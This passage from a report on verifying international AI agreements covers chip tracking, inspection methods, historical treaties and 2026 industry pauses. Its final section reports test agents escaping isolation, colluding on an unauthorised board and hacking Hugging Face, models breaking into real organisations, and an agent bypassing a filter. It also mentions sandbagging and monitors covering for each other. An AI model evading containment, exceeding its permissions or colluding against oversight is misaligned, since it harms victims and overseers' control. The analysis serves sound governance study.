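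A few companies trained most of the models, and in GovSim and the donor game every agent in a group runs on the same model. Copies of one model may cooperate easily because they reason alike, but they can also fail together. Hammond and colleagues list such correlated failures as a danger of relying on similar agents.

The most serious omission from these experiments is a change in power. The contracts in *CoopEval* worked because the software moved the points automatically and no player could interfere with it. An experiment closer to the shifts in power Powell describes would let agents spend their winnings on growth, hidden copies or attacks on the enforcer, then measure how long their agreements lasted.

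## Engineering studies of treaty verification

The software in those games recorded every move, so it always identified who had broken a contract. Rival states would have to detect violations themselves, and a penalty deters cheating only if the chance of detection is high enough. Engineers and policy researchers have studied how states could check each other by watching the chips that train and run AI systems. Chips are easier to watch than data or algorithms because they are physical and expensive, and only a few factories can make them. Most of these studies analyse designs and the ways a cheat might defeat them, and few of the designs have faced a real opponent.

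### What a treaty would have to check

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present a complete draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The researchers think developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe, but they admit that the political will for such a halt does not exist.

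The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10^23. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would forbid training another model on that scale. It would also forbid keeping chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24.

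Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of checking such rules into four tasks:

- confirm that developers trained and ran the models they say they did;
- test whether those models, and the ways people use them, follow the rules;
- make sure that known data centres do no undeclared work;
- make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre.

A cheat will look for the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching violations of the first three kinds but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful cheat faces a 20% risk of being caught.

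A report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is fairly optimistic. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The methods differ greatly in how ready they are:

| Method | Readiness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry that tracks every chip | Proposed | No estimate |
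| Inspectors and cameras on site | Established in nuclear arms control | Could start with the treaty |
| Security features inside chips | On sale, but probably hackable | Several years for new designs |
| Network taps | Pilot under way | Perhaps several months |
| Power meters and other sensors | Proposed, with unsolved problems | Perhaps several months |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Pilot under way | No estimate |
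| Satellite images | Work for large sites | Available now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Established in other fields | Could start at short notice |

### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

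Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would explain much of the remainder but leave around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch has identified the data centres that hold about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large data centres.

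Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and its cooling towers look out of place beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, an automatic classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, though four is a very small sample. Electricity records have a similar limit, because millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a site with 100 chips.

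How much these limits matter depends on the treaty's threshold. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, MIRI's ban starts at the lowest level, while Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets its limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 operations. If hidden H100s ran at half their maximum speed, they would reach the two limits after these times:

| Hidden chips | Chance of finding them | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 |
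|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Good, even if the owner tries to hide them | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Good, unless the owner tries to hide them | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | Poor | 23 days | 64 years |
| 100 | Very poor | 8 months | 640 years |

Someone with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could break MIRI's ban in less than a month, but could not realistically exceed the higher limit. A lower threshold leaves a wider margin of safety against dangerous models, but it requires inspectors to find much smaller sites.

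Owners can also hide large sites, for example underground or underwater. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they note that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. Building a hidden site also creates a risk of leaks. Few companies have built data centres underwater, and if a government hired one, the company's staff could reveal the project.

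Developers might also spread a training run across many small sites. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assume that this will become possible with little loss of efficiency. If it does, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### Checking what the chips do

At a known site, inspectors can always have the operator switch off the chips and then monitor that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this method whenever subtler checks leave doubt. It is reliable, but it also stops permitted work.

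Monitoring also works only while the host government cooperates. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's compute limit in about six hours. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, so a six-hour run might do no harm, but a longer one could. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

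The most precise checks would come from the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a record of each job. Another feature, confidential computing, lets a program use secret data from several parties without showing it to any of them. Some leading chips already have this feature, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic.

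Current chip security features are probably too weak for a treaty. Hackers have often broken such features, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module. Supply chains are another weakness. China would have little reason to trust an American chip, and nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. If the security features proved faulty, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

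Designers could also make chips that block forbidden work. Such chips would enforce the treaty as well as verify compliance, but whoever controlled the permissions could use that control against a rival. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can examine them and attach them to existing chips. A network tap records a random sample of the data that passes between chips, which inspectors can compare with the declared work. Power meters and other sensors help inspectors tell whether the chips are doing anything else. If the declared work explains only 80 of the 100 megawatts that a site uses, the operator has to account for the other 20.

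Sensors always leave some room for cheating. If they are accurate to within 5%, an operator with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000 of them, enough to exceed MIRI's limit in about five days.

Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install separate devices in as little as several months. But Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to tap every connection, and that precise measurements might require a device for each of several million chips. Several months may therefore be enough for a rough first system, but probably not for one that could withstand a determined state.

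Some of this equipment is now in development. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes a pilot it is building that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. This is the builders' own account, and it gives no results yet.

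Re-running means repeating parts of a declared training run to see whether they produce the declared result. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the code and data. Inspectors choose random segments between saved copies, re-run each one from its starting copy, and check whether the result roughly matches the next copy. Suppose a developer has faked 1% of the segments and a check always exposes a fake. Inspectors who check 100 segments have about a 63% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.99^100). With 300 segments, the chance is about 95%.

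A clever developer might invent a training history that passes these checks, and researchers are still working on tests to expose such forgeries. Re-running also covers only the work a developer has declared, so inspectors would still need taps or sensors to detect undeclared work.

### People who could report a violation

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their employer has declared. Employees would also regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them.

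A state could respond by using a small group of loyal people and watching them closely. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% if 200 people know, but 18% if only 20 do.

By taking over programming and research, AI may reduce the number of people needed to violate a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest training the AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation too.

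### What AI could add to inspection

States are reluctant to admit inspectors who might learn their secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing those secrets. For example, an AI inspector could examine a rival's models and data inside a sealed computer, report only whether they comply with the rules, and then be erased.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A model with 100 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, contains 1.6 trillion bits, so even a million answers would carry less than a millionth of that. But a single answer can be valuable if it reveals, say, whether a model can plan a particular kind of attack. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the form of the answers.

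An ordinary program can apply fixed tests. Baker and colleagues suggest that human inspectors or AI agents could perhaps also follow up suspicious results, but humans would be more likely to leak what they saw. Confidential computing already supports simple fixed tests, but an AI inspector that rival states would trust is only an idea.

Harack and colleagues describe how cryptography could support this kind of inspection:

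1. While the developer's chips work, trusted hardware turns the data into a short code called a cryptographic commitment. The code does not reveal the data, but the developer cannot later present different data that fits it.
2. The other side receives the code.
3. The developer later sends the full data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
4. A program there confirms that the data fit the code, tests them against the rules and releases only the result.

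The commitment proves only that the developer has not swapped the data, so tests are needed to check whether the data follow the rules. Cryptographic commitments are well established, but the neutral data centre does not exist, and Harack and colleagues list a plan for building one among the research still needed.

Both sides would also have to trust the program that runs there. The winning entry in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest shows why this is difficult. It was a rigged warhead-inspection program, with much the same job as an AI inspector. When a program reveals less, people have fewer clues that it is giving false answers.

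Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs for the measuring devices that both sides examine. The same precautions would help with ordinary programs. Harack and colleagues also propose running two independent verification systems at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat both. An AI inspector would be harder to vet than the contest's programs, because experts cannot read a neural network's weights the way they read code. AI could help experts search ordinary programs for hidden faults, but it could also help a cheat hide them.

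A simpler use of AI would be to search large collections of records. Suppose inspectors have the electricity records of two million businesses and a program that wrongly flags 1% of them as possible data centres. That would produce 20,000 false alarms, far too many to visit. AI systems might check each one against building permits, sales records and satellite images until only a few hundred remained. This would not find a hidden site that left no unusual traces in any of these records.

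### How better algorithms weaken a cap

A compute cap limits how much computing developers use, but the treaty aims to limit what their models can do. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computing produces a more capable model. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, after three years under a fixed cap, a run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would originally have taken 27 times as many (3 × 3 × 3), or 2.7 × 10^25.

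The draft dates from November 2025, so if the trend has continued, its limit already permitted almost three times as much by October 2026. If algorithms improved faster, by a factor of 16 each year, the limit would permit 4,096 times as much after three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

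*Keep the Future Human* proposes that an international agency could lower the limit to make up for better algorithms. To keep the permitted level of ability constant for three years, MIRI's limit would have to fall from 10^24 operations to about 4 × 10^22 at the slower rate, or 2 × 10^20 at the faster one. At the slower rate, the limit on chips outside monitored sites would also have to fall from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100, so owning even one would require monitoring. If the limits kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

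For this reason, their draft also restricts research that could make AI more capable. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, a fixed cap would permit 3.4 times as much after three years, rather than 27 times as much. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. But a new idea leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre, and an approach other than today's neural networks might need much less computing power.

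Baker and colleagues doubt that compute limits could hold back a given level of ability forever. They see verification mainly as a way for governments to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If a dangerous training run needs 10,000 chips today and inspectors can find any site with more than 100, algorithms would have to become a hundred times more efficient before a cheat could do the run undetected. That would take about four years at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one. Under those conditions, inspectors could delay some of the effects of competitive selection but could not stop it permanently.

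### What nobody can yet verify

Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI-controlled weapons to remain very hard to verify even after five years of work. The weapons move around, and armed forces do not want rivals to examine them. Small-scale use of AI is also hard to verify, since most of the methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Someone who already had a dangerous model might need far fewer chips to run it. Scher and colleagues warn that once such a model exists, a treaty would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would require more intrusive checks.

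A model's goals are harder still to verify. Inspectors could confirm that a developer gave a model an agreed safety test and reported the true score, but the test might not measure the danger. A model might also deliberately perform worse than it could, and Harack and colleagues list this "sandbagging" as an open problem. Reading the model's weights does not solve it. Scher and colleagues note that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training.

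A compute cap applies to a model whatever its goals are, but a treaty that relied on an AI enforcer or a joint successor would require the states to know that system's goals. Two states could record every step of such a system's training, re-run samples and confirm that neither side had changed the data, and still not know what the system would do once it controlled their weapons.

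## Historical and biological cases of rivals brought under a common rule

Rivals have often tried to bind themselves to a common rule without any help from AI. Whether the rule held has depended largely on what a cheat could gain, how easily others could see the cheating, and who could punish it:

| Case | Gain from cheating | Could others see it? | Enforcer | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
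| Fishers of Alanya | A better catch that day | Yes, at once | The fishers | At least from the 1970s into the 1980s |
| American states | Keeping money owed to the common treasury | Yes | Nobody until 1789, then a federal government | Since 1789, with one civil war |
| Montreal Protocol | Slightly cheaper chemicals | Yes, after some years | Other members, through trade limits | Since 1989 |
| Baruch Plan | A nuclear arsenal | Uncertain | A proposed world authority | Never began |
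| Biological Weapons Convention | A secret weapon | Hardly ever | The UN Security Council, subject to vetoes | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| New START | Some extra warheads | Yes, while inspections continued | The other side, by retaliating | 2011 to 2026 |

### Fishers who policed themselves

The ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed in his 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons" that only a state could stop people from ruining a shared resource, either by managing it or by enforcing property rights. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected counterexamples, including the Alanya fishery that Assadi uses. In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers there were quarrelling over the best spots, sometimes violently. They agreed to limit the number of licences and listed fishing spots far enough apart that one boat's nets would not affect another's catch. Each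 September they drew lots for starting positions. Every boat then moved one spot east each day until January, and one spot west each day afterwards, so everyone got a turn at the best spots.

A fisher who took a good spot out of turn would find its rightful user already there or on the way. The person with the most to lose from a violation therefore did the inspecting, and it took no extra effort. Cheats gained one good day's fishing and then had to face their neighbours in the coffeehouse.

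The Turkish state had some role, since the fishers left a copy of the list with the mayor and the local police, but they rarely needed help from either. Ostrom also described Swiss and Japanese farmers who had managed common land for centuries without relying on the state. These cases refute the claim that rivals always need a ruler above them. They are weaker evidence about contests for power, because cheating did not make a fisher better able to cheat again, whereas a developer that secretly trained a more capable AI system might gain that advantage.

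### How the American states gave up their veto

Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, the American Congress could ask the states for money but could not make them pay. In October 1781 it asked for $8 million, and more than two years later it had received about $1.5 million. Better verification would have made no difference, because everyone could already see which states had not paid, and each state still did better by leaving the common debts to the others.

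Changing the Articles of Confederation required every state's consent. Rhode Island alone blocked a 5% import duty in 1782, and New York blocked a later version in 1786. The Constitution written in 1787 avoided this problem by requiring only nine of the thirteen states to ratify it, and it would take effect only among the states that did. Rhode Island stayed out until 1790 and joined soon after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

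The new government could tax people without asking the states, and had its own courts and army. The Constitution also barred states from taxing imports or keeping troops in peacetime without Congress's consent. When farmers in western Pennsylvania resisted a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington raised about 13,000 militiamen against them. In 1861, eleven states tried to leave the Union, and more than 600,000 soldiers died in the war that kept them in it.

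Assadi uses the Confederation to show that the line between a treaty and a government can be blurry. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as whatever successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force in a territory. By that definition, it is unclear whether the United States was one state or many before 1789. A world confederation could be just as ambiguous. The American one could not make its members pay until they gave it force of its own.

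The thirteen states had advantages that today's great powers lack. They shared a language and a legal tradition, they had just fought a war as allies, and they feared Britain and Spain. No state was strong enough to defeat all the others. The bargain also harmed people who had no part in making it. The Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and slaveholding states gained extra House seats by counting three fifths of the people they enslaved.

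### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances.

Cheating brought little gain because companies had substitutes, and some large producers expected to profit from selling them. Members also agreed not to trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so each new member shrank the market left to outsiders and made staying out more costly. Richer countries paid for much of the change in poorer ones. Together these measures changed the payoffs as well as the level of trust, as solving a prisoner's dilemma requires.

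CFCs also mix into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no new production. Other researchers traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

Detection took about six years, which was tolerable because the ozone layer changes slowly. The same delay would be too long for the uploads in the earlier example. If violators doubled every nine days and everyone else every ten, the violators' share would rise from one in a million to half in about five years. The Montreal Protocol shows that every great power can accept and mostly obey the same rule without a world government, but no country could have used CFCs to dominate the others.

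### The Baruch Plan and who disarms first

Atomic weapons offered that kind of gain. In June 1946, when only the United States had them, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining.

The American advisers who drafted the original scheme doubted that inspectors could reliably tell peaceful nuclear work from military work. They therefore proposed that only the authority be allowed to mine or enrich uranium, which would make any other uranium mine or enrichment plant a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants in its territory, the others would have clear warning and would still have plants on their own soil. Baruch added that no permanent member of the Security Council should be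 able to veto the punishment of a violator.

The plan failed because the two sides disagreed about whether disarmament or controls should come first. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons before setting up controls. The American plan would have required Soviet leaders to open their territory and stop their own programme while their rival kept its bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its advantage before it could check anyone else. Without the veto, the Soviet Union could also expect to be outvoted, because most members of the United Nations sided with the United States. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

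This closely resembles the commitment problem that Powell describes. But historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that denied him the bomb, and about how much American leaders wanted their own plan to succeed. A trusted neutral enforcer might have solved the problem of who went first, though it could not have helped if one side wanted the weapon more than it wanted an agreement.

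### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly enlarged its secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders argued for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned how large the programme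 was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

The case counts against relying heavily on whistleblowers. The programme's staff kept silent for well over a decade. If just 1,000 people had understood its purpose, and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been less than one in 20,000. But people in a police state do not decide independently, because the same fear deters all of them. Many of the staff also did not know the full purpose of their work.

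Inspection would have been hard even with Soviet consent, because a plant that grows microbes for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Countries later spent years negotiating a verification system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. The treaty may still have discouraged some governments from starting weapons programmes, but there is no way to know how many.

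### Nuclear limits until 2026

Nuclear arms control has done better. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 it had an estimated 12,187, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The end of the Cold War explains part of that fall, since both sides had less reason to keep so many, but treaties also made the cuts easier to trust. The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads and provided for inspections until it expired in 2009, according to Deep Cuts, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts.

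Its successor, New START, lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could make 18 on-site inspections a year, and every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. By February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law.

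A small violation would have gained either side very little. A country with 1,550 warheads can already destroy its rival's cities, and a hundred more would not protect its own. Each side could count silos and bombers by satellite, but only inspectors on the ground could check how many warheads a missile carried.

The United States and Russia suspended the treaty's inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty while promising to respect its limits. The United States retaliated by withholding its own data and notifications, but Russia did not resume participation. Russia last declared its warheads in September 2022, reporting 1,549, one below the limit. American officials thought Russia was probably still under the limit at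 the end of that year, but the Arms Control Association, a campaign group, reported that they could not confirm this for the whole year.

New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits, and President Trump turned him down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial critical of Trump. His administration wanted a new agreement that included China.

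China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. SIPRI notes that even if China passed 1,000 by 2030, it would have only about a quarter of the current stockpile of either Russia or the United States. China uses this gap to justify staying out of talks. American officials have said China's buildup affects which limits they can accept with Russia.

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they announced no steps towards limits. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented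 summit* (2026).

The United States and Russia still follow several older agreements that restrain them, such as one to warn each other before certain missile launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests extending such warnings to China. It also cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to exceed 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it fills every launcher it has. China could therefore accept the old limit of 700 without giving up much, but the limit would restrain it very little.

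### How organisms suppress competition among their parts

Evolution has repeatedly joined independent units into larger ones. Biologists call the biggest of these changes the major evolutionary transitions. The mitochondria that supply energy to animal and plant cells descend from free-living bacteria. Single cells evolved into bodies with trillions of cells, and some solitary insects evolved to live in colonies that behave almost like one animal.

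Natural selection does not stop inside these larger units, because a part that multiplies faster than its neighbours still gains a larger share. Lasting organisms have ways to limit this competition:

- Most animals grow from a single fertilised egg, so their cells begin with almost identical genes. A liver cell that outgrew its neighbours would not pass on anything that the animal's eggs or sperm do not already carry.
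- When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each of its two copies of a gene usually has an equal chance of being passed on.
- Honeybee workers eat nearly all the eggs that other workers lay, which leaves reproduction to the queen.
- Some genes stop damaged cells from dividing or make them destroy themselves.

Cancer develops when these controls fail. A cell acquires mutations that let it divide when it should not, and its descendants compete with the rest of the body for space and nutrients. Those that best evade the immune system become more common. Selection favours these cells for their immediate reproductive success, even though the tumour normally dies with the body. About one person in five develops cancer at some point, even though evolution has been refining the controls for hundreds of millions of years.

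A world authority might face something similar if its own departments or AI systems competed for resources. Fabiano and Caleiro argue in *What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There* that rival groups would keep forming inside any system of global cooperation. If a society banned all favouritism except within families, larger factions would grow from families. Without families, pairs of people who had worked together before would find it easier to deal with each other than with strangers. Preventing every such group would mean abolishing lasting relationships and leadership, which would destroy much of what the cooperation was meant to protect.

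### What a world authority would lack

Organisms keep controls on their cells because they compete with other organisms. Animals that died of cancer while young left fewer offspring, so genes for better controls spread. Elephants have far more cells than humans but do not get more cancer. One reason may be that they carry about 20 copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans have one. Protection is weaker late in life, partly because a cancer that appears after an animal has reproduced has little effect on its number of offspring.

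A small example shows how much this outside competition matters. Suppose two groups each contain cooperators and cheats. In each group the cheats multiply 10% more than the cooperators, but the group with more cooperators grows faster overall:

| | Before | After | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative group | 80 cooperators, 20 cheats | 160 cooperators, 44 cheats | Falls from 80% to 78% |
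| Mostly cheating group | 20 cooperators, 80 cheats | 20 cooperators, 88 cheats | Falls from 20% to 19% |
| Both together | 100 cooperators, 100 cheats | 180 cooperators, 132 cheats | Rises from 50% to 58% |

Cooperators lose ground to cheats within each group but gain overall. The gain lasts only if new groups keep forming, as happens in animals, where each generation starts again from single cells. If the cooperative group were the only one in the world, cooperators would only lose ground, and cheats would outnumber them after about 15 rounds if nothing else changed.

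A singleton would escape competition from outside, which is the reason for creating it, but no healthier rival could replace it if it decayed. Assadi observes that no state has ever ruled the whole world and that no organism has included all of life, at least since life began. So history and biology offer no example of a large unit that stayed sound without rivals.

Unlike evolution, the designers of such an authority could compare its AI systems with stored originals, or let parts of the world try different rules and copy the ones that worked. Organisms have nothing like a deliberate audit, so cancer does not show that audits would fail. But the body's controls evolved through selection across countless animals, whereas a single world authority might have to get its audits right with no other authority's failures to learn from.

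Fabiano and Caleiro also argue that groups that feel no hostility to outsiders tend to lose to groups that do, so a peaceful society would be vulnerable to any aggressive faction that survived. A commenter replied that tolerant groups form alliances more easily and could together outmatch the aggressive ones. Fabiano and Caleiro add that a single world society would lose the protection of having separate nations, which rarely all fail in the same way at once.

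### How far the cases apply to AI

No institution has yet held every great power to a limit on its main sources of military strength, by force or by consent. That is a reason to doubt that one could, but there have been few attempts. If a method had a 39% chance of success each time, six independent and comparable attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty, so six failures would not prove success unlikely. The real attempts were not very similar, and they were not independent, since the same two superpowers decided most of the nuclear ones.

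Historians and political scientists choose cases after they know the results, which can mislead in either direction. The Montreal Protocol is famous because it worked. A treaty may also look successful because nobody has detected cheating, as the Biological Weapons Convention did to many people in the 1970s. The political scientist George Downs and two colleagues argued in the 1990s that states obey most treaties because most treaties require little beyond what those states would have done anyway. If so, compliance with easy agreements is weak evidence that states would obey a demanding one.

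None of these agreements had an enforcer that both sides could inspect, that did not age, and that could watch thousands of sites at once. An AI with these traits might have helped most with biological weapons, where outsiders could not see the violations. It might also have held both sides to a timetable under the Baruch Plan, if Soviet and American leaders had trusted it and wanted a deal. But AI could also raise the reward for cheating far above the value of a few extra warheads, so a rule would need much better enforcement to hold as well as New START did.

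Better detection would probably not have saved New START, because Russia turned the inspectors away openly and the United States knew about it the next day. To keep the inspections going, an AI system would have needed the power to overrule the Russian government inside Russia, and Russia would have had to grant that power years earlier, while relations were still good.

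## Attempts to slow the AI race in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, leading AI developers held back some of their own work, and the United States and China began to discuss the dangers of AI. Most of the restraint came from one company reacting to its own accidents. A company can restrain itself without trusting its rivals, so this is weak evidence that rivals could agree to slow down.

### Anthropic's conditional pledge

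Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as models reach certain levels of capability and risk (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). In earlier versions, Anthropic also promised to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

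The old promise bound only Anthropic. No outsider could enforce it, and Anthropic later rewrote it. If Anthropic had paused, any rival that continued development would have gained an advantage, which the new condition is meant to prevent.

If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, none of them would have to pause in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

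### Agents that cooperated without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found a way to communicate, and many broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The next month, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

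*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective" in which some sacrificed themselves for the group. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was writing about a competitor, but he says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

Hundreds of agents cooperated in this attack without any contract or penalty to enforce cooperation. But they all came from one developer and were taking the same kind of test, so they probably had little reason to betray each other. Rivals negotiating a treaty would have conflicting goals and might gain a great deal by cheating. The attack is therefore an example of what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, and it is weak evidence about whether AI systems with opposing goals could keep an agreement.

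The attack is more informative about the risks of using AI systems as inspectors. It suggests that monitors should come from outside the population they watch, as Mohseni recommends, because agents that work together against a test they are taking may also cover for one another.

### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and on 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some training.

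OpenAI paused work again in September, this time on training its top AI models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an agent in training that had got around a filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

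Much of the affected work was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error:

| Developer | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
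| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |

Each company bound only itself and decided for itself when to resume. Its rivals had no right to check that the work had stopped.

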